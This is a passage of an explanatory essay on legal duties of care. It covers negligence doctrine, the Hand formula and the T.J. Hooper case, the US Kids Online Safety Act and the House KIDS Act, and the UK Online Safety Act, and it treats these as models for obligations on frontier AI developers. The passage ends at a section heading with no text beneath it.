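# Child-safety duties of care as a model for frontier AI developer obligations

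## What a duty of care is

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take precautions against harming other people. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, doctors to their patients, and manufacturers to the people who use their goods. In Britain, the United States and other common-law countries, judges developed the idea case by case, mostly in lawsuits over accidents. Legislatures later wrote versions of it into statutes, such as those on workplace safety. More recently, lawmakers have tried to apply it to technology companies in two groups of bills.

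One group concerns children online. The best-known American example is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a Senate bill that would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" in their design to mitigate a list of harms to minors, including substance use disorders and sexual abuse (CT Mirror, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The other group concerns the risk that frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models, helps to cause mass casualties or enormous damage. California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In 2026, US senators were negotiating a federal version. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that the commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Companies would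 also have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The Senate Commerce Committee is handling both efforts. On 5 August 2026 it approved KOSA and put off a larger AI bill until after the summer recess. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, had said he wanted to focus on child safety. The two efforts also use similar wording, calling for reasonable care or reasonable steps in product design to prevent a named set of harms. It is less clear that the legal idea works the same way for a social media feed as for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. That depends largely on which parts of ordinary negligence law each bill keeps.

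### The elements of negligence

Negligence is civil liability for harm that a person or firm causes by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant has to prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Suppose a shopkeeper mops his floor and puts out no warning sign, and a customer slips and breaks her wrist. The shopkeeper owes a duty to the people he invites in. He breached it if a reasonable shopkeeper would have put out a sign or dried the floor. The breach caused the injury if she would not have fallen had he done so. Courts also require that the harm be foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in his position would have anticipated harm of that kind. A fall on a wet floor easily meets that test. The damage is the broken wrist and the resulting medical bills and lost wages.

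If any one element is missing, the claim fails. If the customer tripped over her own shoelace, the missing sign made no difference. If she crossed the wet floor unharmed, the shopkeeper was just as careless, but she has no claim for damages. The second case matters for AI because, as a rule, no one can recover damages in negligence from a developer that releases a dangerous model without testing it if no harm results.

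Lawyers distinguish the duty of care, which determines whether someone has to take care at all, from the standard of care, which determines how much. Some definitions combine the two. For example, a proposed EU directive, abandoned in early 2025, defined a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct" for avoiding damage to legally protected interests (quoted in *Catastrophic Liability*, a 2025 paper on liability for frontier AI by Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues). This section keeps them separate because two bills can impose the same duty on a company but require very different amounts of precaution.

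### How much care is reasonable

The ordinary standard in negligence is reasonable care, meaning the precautions that a reasonable person or firm would take in the same situation. The best-known attempt to make this standard precise is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeals case about a sunken barge.

In January 1944, a tug was moving barges in New York Harbor when the mooring lines of one of them, the *Anna C*, gave way and six barges drifted off. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near her bottom, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore the evening before.

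Hand divided the loss according to what the bargee's absence had caused. The men handling the lines would have ignored any protest from him, so his absence had not caused the barges to break loose, and the barge's owner could recover in full for the collision. But a bargee on board would have found the hole and called for help, so if his absence was careless, the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

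Whether it was careless depended, Hand wrote, on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable when

B < P × L

that is, when the precaution would have cost less than the harm it guards against, discounted by the chance of that harm. Take a firm that faces a 5% chance of causing a $50 million loss, and a precaution costing $1 million that would remove the risk. The expected loss is 0.05 × $50 million, or $2.5 million. That is more than $1 million, so reasonable care requires the precaution. If the precaution cost $3 million, it would not.

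In the example, the precaution works completely, but few precautions do. If the same $1 million precaution only lowered the chance of the $50 million loss from 5% to 4%, it would reduce the expected loss by $500,000, and the firm could leave it out without being negligent. The cost of a precaution should therefore be compared with how much it reduces expected harm. A firm can spend heavily on safety and still be negligent for skipping one cheap and effective step.

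Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that the harbour was crowded, that wartime work was hurried and the January days short, and that careless handling of the lines was to be expected in those conditions. He weighed this against the burden on the bargee, who "must go ashore at times", and ruled only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The formula is best used to organise an argument, since it identifies which facts matter and whether each one counts for or against negligence. American judges mostly do not give juries the formula, and instead instruct them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. Where the harm would be enormous and has never happened, estimates of P and L are both close to guesswork.

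### Why industry custom does not settle the matter

Hand had held fifteen years earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), that common practice in a trade does not decide whether a firm took reasonable care. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau's station at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, influenced by the morning forecast or by one another's example. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed the forecasts because the only radio receivers aboard belonged to the masters personally and were not working.

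The tugs' owner could point out that only one coastal line supplied its tugs with receivers. Hand answered that a trade's common practice is usually reasonable but never determines what is reasonable, because a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, and they warned crews of dangers they could not otherwise learn of. Causation was easy to show, since the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would certainly have put in had he received the evening forecast. The barges were also unseaworthy, so Hand's court held tug and barge jointly liable to the owners of the coal, each for failing in its own duty.

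Lawyers remember the case for Hand's remark about custom, though he did not strictly need it. He found "no custom at all as to receiving sets", because some tugs had them and some did not. He reasoned more narrowly that when some firms have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack.

Kierans and colleagues apply *Hooper* to AI. They argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already have potential legal force, because a court can consult them when deciding what was reasonable, even though no regulator enforces them. This seems right, but under *Hooper* a developer that fully follows an industry standard may still be found negligent if the standard omitted safeguards that were cheap and available. Only a handful of companies train frontier models,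 so a court has little reason to defer to their customs. If one of them adopts an inexpensive safeguard that works, the others will find it harder to defend not having it.

### Strict liability and defective design

Negligence depends on fault, whereas under strict liability the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and for keeping wild animals. A demolition firm that took every sensible precaution still has to pay if its blasting cracks a neighbour's wall. The claimant has to prove causation and damage, but not breach.

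Product liability covers harm from defective goods. A product can be defective because the factory made one unit badly, because the maker failed to warn of a danger, or because the design is unsafe in every unit sold. American courts apply something close to true strict liability to badly made units. Design defects are harder to judge, because almost any product could be made safer if the maker spent more. For these, the courts mostly use one of two tests. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and in many states the claimant must show that the maker could have used a reasonable safer design.

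The second test looks a lot like Hand's. A stepladder that folds under an adult's weight is defective if a two-dollar brace would have prevented it, and a maker who left out the brace was probably negligent too. But in negligence a court judges the maker's conduct, including how it tested the ladder and what it knew, while in a design defect case it judges the ladder itself.

KOSA's duty combines the two by applying negligence's standard of reasonable care to the design of a product. This fits fairly well for a feature such as autoplay, which somebody chose to build and could switch off. It fits less well for an AI model's ability to assist with a cyberattack, which may emerge from general training without anyone having chosen it. In suits over social media and chatbots, courts have begun to consider how far software counts as a product with a design.

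### Duties made by judges and duties made by legislatures

Courts enforce a judge-made duty of care after an injury. The victim sues, a court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and the usual remedy is money. Nobody inspects the defendant beforehand, but the prospect of paying damages is meant to make firms careful in advance. Judges work out what reasonable care means case by case.

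A statutory duty is one that a legislature writes, usually with an official to enforce it. The legislature need not keep all four elements. Under food hygiene law, for example, an inspector who finds rats in a restaurant kitchen can close it before any customer falls ill, because the duty and the breach are enough without proof of causation or damage.

The federal proposal for frontier AI follows the hygiene model. Under the terms Rozen described, the commerce secretary could ask developers for evidence of their precautions and send government auditors to test their products. The government might also be able to block a model's release, subject to challenge in federal court. None of these powers depends on anyone having been hurt. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". Courts have spent generations deciding what reasonable care means in a shop or on a tug, but hardly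 any of those cases would fit a new statutory duty for AI developers. The officials enforcing the duty would therefore do much of the early work of defining it.

Some statutes rely on private lawsuits instead, or as well. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin would let more victims of online child sexual exploitation sue platforms. It covers platforms that "intentionally, knowingly or recklessly" promoted or facilitated the abuse, according to Mollenkamp (2026), *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. Victims also need access to a court for the right to be useful. In November 2026 the same senators introduced a second bill, which would prevent companies from using agreements signed before a dispute to force such claims into private arbitration. At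 a hearing the next day, Hawley said that the gaming platform Roblox holds victims to such agreements, and the law professor Myriam Gilles told the subcommittee that a right to sue which ends in secret arbitration is one "in name only". Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers.

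Judge-made and statutory duties can apply to the same conduct. In the tugboat case, a federal statute on ships' radios required a transmitter for calling for help, but Hand held that the statute had no bearing on whether a prudent owner would also carry a receiver. Unless a legislature provides otherwise, a company that obeys a safety statute can still be negligent.

### Where the laws stood in December 2026

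The Senate approved KOSA 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never took it up. In June 2026 the House passed its own child-safety package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, by 267 votes to 117. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, noted that the package omits the duty of care. House supporters had cited First Amendment and censorship concerns, and KOSA's Senate sponsors called the package "dead on arrival". The federal AI proposal faces a different obstacle. President Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate and suggested he would not sign new rules for AI.

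Of the laws below that are in force, only the British one uses the term "duty of care" for what it requires. The American ones prescribe particular safeguards or disclosures.

| Law or bill | Status, December 2026 | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act (US Senate) | Not law; committee approval on 5 August 2026 | Social media, online game, messaging and video streaming platforms | Reasonable care in design, against listed harms to minors |
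| KIDS Act (US House) | Not law; House passage in June 2026 | Online platforms | Safety measures for minors, without a duty of care |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | In force; main safety duties since 2025 | Search services and services that host users' content | Risk assessment and proportionate measures |
| SB 243 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Listed safeguards, including a protocol on suicide and self-harm |
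| AI companion law (New York) | In force since November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | A protocol on suicide and self-harm; notice that the companion is not human |
| AB 1064 (California) | Not law; governor's veto in October 2025 | Operators of companion chatbots | No companion chatbots for children if listed harms are foreseeable |
| SB 1047 (California) | Not law; governor's veto in September 2024 | Developers of the costliest AI models | Reasonable care against critical harms |
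| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Disclosure, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
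| Federal frontier AI proposal (US Senate) | Not law; no public text as of mid-September 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Reasonable steps against catastrophic risks |

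## Reasonable care over design features: the Kids Online Safety Act

KOSA's duty of care is a single sentence, and most of the rest of the bill consists of specific safeguards, parental controls and reporting rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the current version, the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), on 14 May 2025 with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the leaders of both parties in the Senate. She also offered the text as an amendment to that year's budget bill, so the Congressional Record printed it. The Commerce Committee approved a revised text, the Blackburn substitute, in August 2026. Later that month the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service compared the substitute with the House bill in its *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

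Under the 2025 text, a platform must take reasonable care "in the creation and implementation of any design feature" to prevent or reduce seven listed harms to minors. The duty applies where "a reasonable and prudent person" would agree that the platform could reasonably have foreseen the harm and that the feature is a contributing factor. The August substitute keeps the opening words but seems to narrow the list of harms slightly.

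### Platforms and design features

The duty applies to social media and similar online platforms, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services, if minors use them or are reasonably likely to. The bill defines an "online platform" as a service that mainly provides a forum for users' own content. It exempts email, schools, libraries, news sites, non-profits and products that are mainly business-to-business software. A company that only sells AI model access to other businesses would fall outside the duty.

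A design feature is any component that leads minors to use the platform more often, for longer or more actively, or that encourages them to. The bill gives these examples:

- infinite scrolling or autoplay
- rewards for frequent use or time spent
- notifications and push alerts
- badges and other visual awards for use
- personalised features, including recommendation systems
- in-game purchases
- filters that alter a person's appearance

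The examples are not exhaustive, and the definition is very broad. Faster video loading would count, for example, because it probably increases the time minors spend on an app. The main limit on the duty is the need to connect a feature to a listed harm. Even so, the definition leaves out some serious failings. Employing too few people to read abuse reports, for instance, is hard to describe as a feature that increases use.

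The words "creation and implementation" cover both the decision to build a feature and the way a company runs it, including its default settings. A platform that launched autoplay years ago would therefore probably still have to take reasonable care in how it runs the feature today.

### Reasonable care and the listed harms

The duty clause does not define reasonable care or list factors, such as the platform's size, for judging it. A court would presumably borrow from negligence and compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would avoid, as Hand did. It could also look at what other platforms do. The Congressional Research Service notes that Instagram makes new teenage accounts private by default and lets parents set daily time limits, and that TikTok and Snapchat also offer safeguards. Under *Hooper*, such measures would be good evidence that a precaution is practicable, but matching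 them would not be a complete defence. The briefing also mentions a study that found some platforms' child-safety features do not work as described, so a court would have to check both that a safeguard exists and that it works.

The list of harms is closed, unlike the list of design features. The table compares it with the list in the House's KIDS Act.

| Harm to minors | Senate text, 2025 | Senate substitute, August 2026 | House KIDS Act |
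|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behaviours | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diagnosable depressive and anxiety disorders related to compulsive usage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Severe violence or harassment | Physical violence or online harassment | Threats of physical violence | Threats of physical violence |
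| Sexual exploitation and abuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution, sale or use of drugs, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Financial harm | From unfair or deceptive practices | From deceptive practices | From deceptive practices |

The entries for the substitute follow the Congressional Research Service, which describes the substitute's list as the House's four harms plus the three on mental health and compulsive usage. If that summary is exact, the list no longer includes online harassment as a harm in itself or financial practices that are unfair but not deceptive.

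The item on depression and anxiety covers only disorders that have clinically diagnosable symptoms and are related to compulsive usage. Compulsive usage means persistent and repetitive use that significantly affects a major life activity, such as sleeping, learning or socialising. The item does not cover a boy who uses the app for only twenty minutes a day and becomes depressed because classmates mock his photographs. Patterns of compulsive usage are a separate item on the list, so an enforcer could rely on behaviour alone, without a medical diagnosis.

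### Foreseeability, contribution and age

Foreseeability is an objective test, so a company could not defend itself by showing that none of its executives had thought about the harm. But the harm must be foreseeable "by the covered platform", so the company's own information matters. A streaming service with years of viewing records and internal studies could foresee more than a start-up.

"Contributing factor" is a looser causal link than negligence usually requires, since the harm might have happened anyway. If a teenager sleeps badly because of exams, an unhappy home and a phone, the phone can still be a contributing factor. The clause sets no minimum contribution. It refers to harms to minors in general, which suggests that an enforcer could rely on data about many users rather than trace the causes of one child's harm.

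Two rules of construction limit the duty. A platform does not have to stop minors from deliberately searching for or requesting content, or from finding material about preventing the listed harms. A girl who searches for extreme diets may therefore find them, but the search exception does not cover a recommendation system that then fills her feed with more.

Government bodies also may not enforce the duty based on the viewpoint users express in protected speech. For example, an official could not take action against a platform because its users' posts support gay rights. Blumenthal has gone further. He told CT Mirror that the bill is "content neutral", and he has said that it would not allow officials to sue over content or speech. But the rule as written covers only viewpoint, so an official could perhaps still cite the amount of dieting content in a feed as evidence that the feed contributes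 to eating disorders. This is one source of the free-speech objections to the bill.

A minor is anyone under 17. Under the bill, a platform knows that a user is a minor if it has actual knowledge or "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". For example, a court might find that a platform knew if an account gave an adult's birth date but followed a middle school's sports teams and posted from its classrooms. The substitute would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, issue guidance with examples.

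This knowledge standard applies to the safeguards and parental tools, but the sentence that creates the duty of care does not contain the word "knows". A platform that could not have known a user's age may have a defence for failing to give her the safeguards, but it has no equivalent defence under the duty of care if minors are likely to use the service and the harm to them is foreseeable. It could comply with the duty by changing a feature for everybody, without checking anyone's age.

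### Autoplay and a 14-year-old

Suppose a 14-year-old opens a video-sharing app at ten most evenings and searches for a football clip. Autoplay runs one video after another until about two in the morning. After several months she is sleeping five hours a night and failing two classes. She gave a false birth date when she signed up.

The app is a covered platform because users upload the videos and many of them are teenagers. The bill names autoplay as a design feature. At 14 she is a minor, and her false birth date does not affect the duty. Her use is persistent and repetitive and significantly affects her sleep and learning, so it meets the definition of compulsive usage. She has no diagnosed disorder, but an enforcer can rely on the item covering patterns of use.

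The next question is whether the harm was foreseeable. The company's records show thousands of accounts with the same late-night pattern, many of them apparently belonging to teenagers, so a reasonable and prudent person would probably agree that the company could have foreseen compulsive use. Suppose also that the company once switched autoplay off for a random group of users and their viewing after midnight fell by a fifth. Other things keep teenagers awake too, but that experiment is strong evidence that autoplay is a contributing factor.

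The company could reply that the bill protects her searches for content. That protection covers the football clip but not the videos autoplay chose afterwards. The viewpoint rule does not help the company either, because the case would be the same whatever the videos were about.

The remaining question is whether the company took reasonable care. Suppose that switching autoplay off by default for likely teenagers would cost $2 million a year in engineering and lost advertising, and would end compulsive use for 10,000 of them, which works out to $200 a year for each of those teenagers. No court can put an exact price on a year of lost sleep and failed classes, but it could easily conclude that preventing one is worth more than $200. Suppose also that stopping autoplay after an hour would achieve nearly the same result for $300,000. A company that did this would have a good case that it had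 taken reasonable care, even if this particular girl pressed play again every time, because the duty requires sensible precautions and lets the company choose them.

The 2025 text also addresses autoplay more directly, by requiring platforms to limit features such as autoplay by default for users they know are minors. For this girl, the duty of care mainly adds protection if the platform did not know her age. It also covers features and harms for which the bill prescribes no particular safeguard.

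### The House's version

The U.S. House's *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), in the text dated a week before the vote, requires platforms to "establish, implement, maintain, and enforce reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address four harms. These measures must suit the platform's size and complexity and take account of technical feasibility. Under another provision, nothing in this requirement imposes a duty of care.

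Compulsive use is not one of the four harms, so the 14-year-old's case would depend on a separate list of safeguards. If the platform knows that a user is a minor, it must let her limit design features that "result in" her compulsive usage, with the most protective setting as the default. "Know" includes "should have known". The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) predicts that courts will read this as covering what a reasonably diligent company would have learned. A court would therefore ask whether the company should have realised that she was 14 and, if so, whether it gave her a working control with the right default. If the company could not reasonably have known her age, these safeguards would not protect her.

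The House bill also requires more serious harm before use counts as compulsive. The use must substantially limit a major life activity, a test borrowed from disability law, whereas the Senate text requires only a significant impact on such an activity.

The two bills differ more over appearance-altering filters. Suppose a platform's research shows that a slimming filter contributes to eating disorders among girls who use it occasionally. Under the Senate bill, a court would consider whether the company took reasonable care in offering them the filter. The House bill does not list eating disorders as a harm, and its safeguard on design features does not help these girls either, because they do not use the app compulsively.

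For harms that both bills list, the House bill is in some ways broader. If dealers were selling pills to teenagers on a platform, the Senate bill would require the FTC to identify a design feature that contributes to the sales, such as a system that recommends dealers' accounts, and the company would mainly have to defend its product. The House bill would let the FTC challenge the company's whole approach to drug dealing, including how many moderators it employs and how quickly it removes dealers. The company would defend itself with its written rules, staffing records and removal figures, and would have to show that it enforced the rules.

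The disclaimer about a duty of care would make it harder to base a negligence claim on the House requirement, but it would not abolish negligence claims under state law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the House bill preserves state contract, tort and product liability law, and lets states give minors greater protection.

### The dispute over dropping the duty

Blackburn and Blumenthal first introduced KOSA in February 2022, after five hearings on platforms' failures to protect children, according to the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). The Senate passed KOSA 91–3 on 30 July 2024 as part of a larger bill that also covered privacy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024), a House committee approved its own version that September,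 but the full House did not vote and both bills lapsed.

In March 2026 House Republicans advanced a version that did more than omit the duty of care. Representative Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, told The Washington Times (2026) that it "actually bans any duty of care at the federal or state level". The leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee then negotiated a compromise that dropped the provision overriding state child-safety laws and adopted the tougher "should have known" standard, but still left out the duty of care. *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that House leaders removed or changed the most divisive provisions to win votes from both parties. They brought the bill up on 29 June under a fast-track procedure requiring a two-thirds majority. With 384 members voting, it needed 256 votes and got 267.

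In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2026), the Senate sponsors objected that, without the duty, the bill would preserve a status quo in which technology companies use children as "profit centers". On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote, along with two bills on chatbots. KOSA had 75 cosponsors by then, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

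House leaders have mainly cited free speech. Speaker Mike Johnson reportedly called the bill "overbroad" in late 2024, according to The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has followed KOSA for five years without taking a position on it, told The Record that someone has to decide what is reasonable, and that the answer can change from one administration to the next. This is a real drawback of an open standard, although the House bill's "reasonable policies" would leave the FTC with much the same discretion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the duty would push platforms towards age checks, according to IAPP's *US Senate committee approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*. Neither bill requires age checks, but the Congressional Research Service expects that some companies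 might adopt them to be sure of complying.

The sponsors are right that the House bill does much less about mental health and compulsive use, which account for three of the seven harms. The argument that it is "toothless" is weaker for drug dealing and sexual exploitation.

In June, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that the White House and Blackburn were working on a deal in which the White House would support KOSA in exchange for overriding some state AI laws. Child-safety groups were uneasy, and White House officials disagreed among themselves about how many state laws to override.

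After the committee vote, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, could decide whether to hold a full Senate vote. The Record suggested that the bill could gain ground in the session after the November elections. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group critical of the bill, told the newspaper that the results could change the political calculation. Mollenkamp reported that some senators also saw the annual defence bill as a chance to pass online safety legislation. By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted either version. Both will lapse when the session ends in January unless the two chambers agree on a text first.

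## Risk assessment and proportionate measures: the UK Online Safety Act

Part 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets out the "duties of care" of online services in more than fifty pages, compared with one sentence for the duty in KOSA. The British Act requires companies to look for risks in advance, write down what they find and act on it, whereas KOSA relies on an enforcer to show afterwards that a company could have foreseen a harm. Ofcom, the communications regulator, publishes codes that describe suitable measures.

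The duties apply to search engines and to what the Act calls user-to-user services, such as social networks, forums and dating apps, where people can encounter content that other users have posted or shared.

### Assess, act, record, review

A provider starts with a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from illegal content. It must consider who its users are, how likely they are to come across each kind of priority illegal content, and how likely criminals are to use the service for priority offences. Priority offences are those that Parliament singled out, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse. The provider must also identify which functions of the service raise the risk and consider how its business model affects it.

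After assessing its risks, a provider must take proportionate measures in the design or operation of the service to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content and to manage the risks it has identified. These measures may cover algorithms, moderation, staff policies and the blocking of users, among other areas. The British duty clearly covers a shortage of moderators, which is hard to fit into KOSA's definition of a design feature.

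Providers must keep written records of their assessments and measures, and review whether they are complying. They must also assess the effects of any significant change to the service before making it.

Suppose a company runs a forum for computer-game players, many of them 13 or 14, and plans to start suggesting new contacts to users. The company assesses the change and realises that adults could use the suggestions to find children to groom. It decides never to suggest a child's account to an adult, records its reasons and launches the feature. Six months later, its moderators notice that adults are finding children through the membership lists of public groups instead, so the company has to update its assessment and consider further measures. Launching the feature without any assessment would have breached the Act, even if no adult had ever misused it.

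Services that children are likely to use must carry out a further assessment of content that is legal but harmful to children, considering different age groups separately. Their duties then depend on the category of content.

| Category | Examples | What the provider's systems must aim to do |
|---|---|---|
| Priority illegal content | Terrorism, child sexual abuse material | Prevent anyone from encountering it; minimise the time it stays up |
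| Other illegal content | Content linked to offences not on the priority list | Take it down swiftly once the provider knows of it |
| Primary priority content | Pornography; encouragement of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Prevent children of any age from encountering it, with highly effective age checks unless the service bans it for everyone |
| Priority content | Bullying, serious violence | Protect children in the age groups at risk |
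| Non-designated content | Other harmful kinds that the provider identifies | Protect children in the age groups at risk; report the content to Ofcom |

The 14-year-old whom autoplay keeps awake is a harder case here than under KOSA. The children's risk assessment must cover features that affect how much children use a service, and the Act gives content that plays automatically as an example. The provider must then mitigate the risks of harm it has identified. Read literally, this might include lost sleep from harmless football clips, but the Act's categories all describe harmful content, and nothing she watched fits any of them. In June 2024 the Online Safety Act Network's *Response to the Australian Government's Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act* described harms that come purely from design, such as those from addictive features, as difficult to consider in a content-based model.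 The Network coordinates British civil society groups that follow the Act.

Under the Act, whether a measure is proportionate depends mainly on the findings of the risk assessment and on the provider's size and capacity. The findings cover how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, much like P and L in Hand's formula. Ordinary negligence law generally expects the same care from small and large firms doing the same thing, but the Act allows a volunteer-run forum to do less than Facebook.

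Because the required measures depend on the risks a company identifies, it might prefer not to look for them too carefully. Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation, raised this problem with the draft bill, which set no standard for the quality of an assessment. The final Act sets one, so a careless assessment is now a breach in itself. However, for harmful content outside the named categories, the duty to protect children still covers only the kinds that the provider's own assessment has identified.

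### Codes of practice and the safe harbour

To help providers judge which measures are proportionate, the Act requires Ofcom to publish codes of practice recommending particular ones. Under section 49, a provider that adopts the recommended measures relevant to its service counts as complying with the duty. A provider may choose other measures, but it must then have particular regard to users' free expression and privacy, and it risks Ofcom finding its measures inadequate. Departing from a code is not in itself a breach, though Ofcom and the courts must take the code into account where it is relevant.

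This safe harbour reverses the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, under which following the custom of a trade is not a complete defence. A British platform that has adopted every relevant measure in the codes has met its duty, even if the codes omit a cheap and effective safeguard. Someone would have to persuade Ofcom to add that safeguard to the codes.

Issuing a code of practice can take a long time. Ofcom has to consult children's representatives, industry, victims' groups and many others, then submit a draft to the responsible minister, who can direct changes on grounds such as national security. Either House of Parliament then normally has 40 days to reject the draft, and the code takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues it. The wait for the first codes also delayed the safety duties, which did not bind anyone until the relevant code was in force. The Act became law in October 2023, but the illegal-content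 duties began only in March 2025, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026). The children's duties followed that July, and full implementation should come by mid-2027.

Revising a code is also slow. Ofcom opened a consultation on stronger codes on 30 June 2025 (*Online Safety*, 2025). It announced the results, including tougher measures against child sexual abuse material, on 16 November 2026 (*Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). It submitted the draft amendments to the minister the same day (Department for Culture, Media and Sport, *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice*, 2026). The amendments still have to go through Parliament, so they cannot take effect before January 2027, more than 18 months after Ofcom first proposed them.

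### One duty or several

The original idea was much simpler, a single statutory duty of care. Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former adviser to Tony Blair, proposed it in 2018 in blog posts for the Carnegie Trust. They had sketched it on the back of a sandwich packet, according to the University of Essex's *Tackling online harms*.

Woods and Perrin compared a social network to a public space whose owner is responsible for looking after it. A park's owner is responsible for broken railings and unlit paths, but not for what visitors say to one another. Similarly, a platform would be responsible for its own choices, such as how its software ranks posts and how many people it employs to handle complaints. They modelled the duty on workplace safety law, with a regulator to enforce it. A platform could make some wrong decisions about individual posts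 and still comply, as long as it ran its system with care.

Sir Jeremy Wright, culture secretary when the government published its 2019 white paper on online harms, adopted the duty-of-care approach. But the draft bill that followed contained separate duties for different types of content rather than one overarching duty. Carnegie UK also pointed out that the bill required "proportionate" steps rather than the reasonable ones in the white paper.

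Woods thinks that splitting the duty weakened it. In *The dangers of pluralisation* (The Policymaker, 2024), she and Rys Farthing, of the think tank Reset Australia, argued that platforms decide how their recommendation systems work and how many moderators to hire before anyone has posted anything. A general duty would apply to those decisions directly, whereas duties tied to types of content encourage a company to wait until the content appears before deciding what to remove. Duties tied to content also leave gaps, for example around dark patterns, interfaces that trick users into choices they did not intend.

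Carnegie UK gave the example of a Twitter user who complained to Yorkshire Tea after its teabags appeared in a photograph with the politician Rishi Sunak. Many people shared the company's reply and tagged the user, which temporarily swamped the user's account. The harm came from the number of messages, which the platform's sharing and tagging functions made possible, and hardly any of them would have been harmful alone. A law that examines content item by item can easily miss this kind of harm.

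The case for several duties is that they gave companies a clearer idea of what Parliament expected. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, told a House of Lords inquiry on 3 November 2026 that the duty of care rested on a list of priority offences meant to guide companies (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). A list also leaves the regulator less discretion over lawful speech, which would meet one objection to KOSA's open standard. Farthing and Woods accept that technology companies preferred several duties, but attribute the preference to the narrower obligations these involved.

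The Act has not made platforms' duties fully certain. Section 10 requires proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content. Collins, one of the bill's former ministers, thinks this plainly means that platforms must search for such content, but he said that Ofcom's written evidence to the inquiry denied any such obligation. This disagreement about one of the Act's central duties came three years after it became law. Collins added that Canada's new online safety bill avoids the question by expressly ruling out a duty to scan.

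The Lords inquiry also heard that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child-safety duties began. Wright argued that harms might be multiplying as fast as platforms dealt with them, but he also thought Ofcom was doing less than the Act allows. Woods noted that Ofcom's codes concentrated on takedown systems and age checks, the two things the Act specifically requires. She had assumed the regulator would go further without explicit instruction.

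Woods still prefers the duty-of-care approach, but her observation also supports the case for explicit duties. A regulator that acts mainly where a statute is explicit would probably have done even less with one general duty. A general duty has an advantage only if the regulator is confident enough to use it, and that is hard to guarantee in legislation.

Australia considered the same choice in its 2024 review of its own Online Safety Act. The terms of reference included whether to add a duty of care towards users, and Farthing and Woods wrote their article to argue for a single duty.

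### The chatbots left outside

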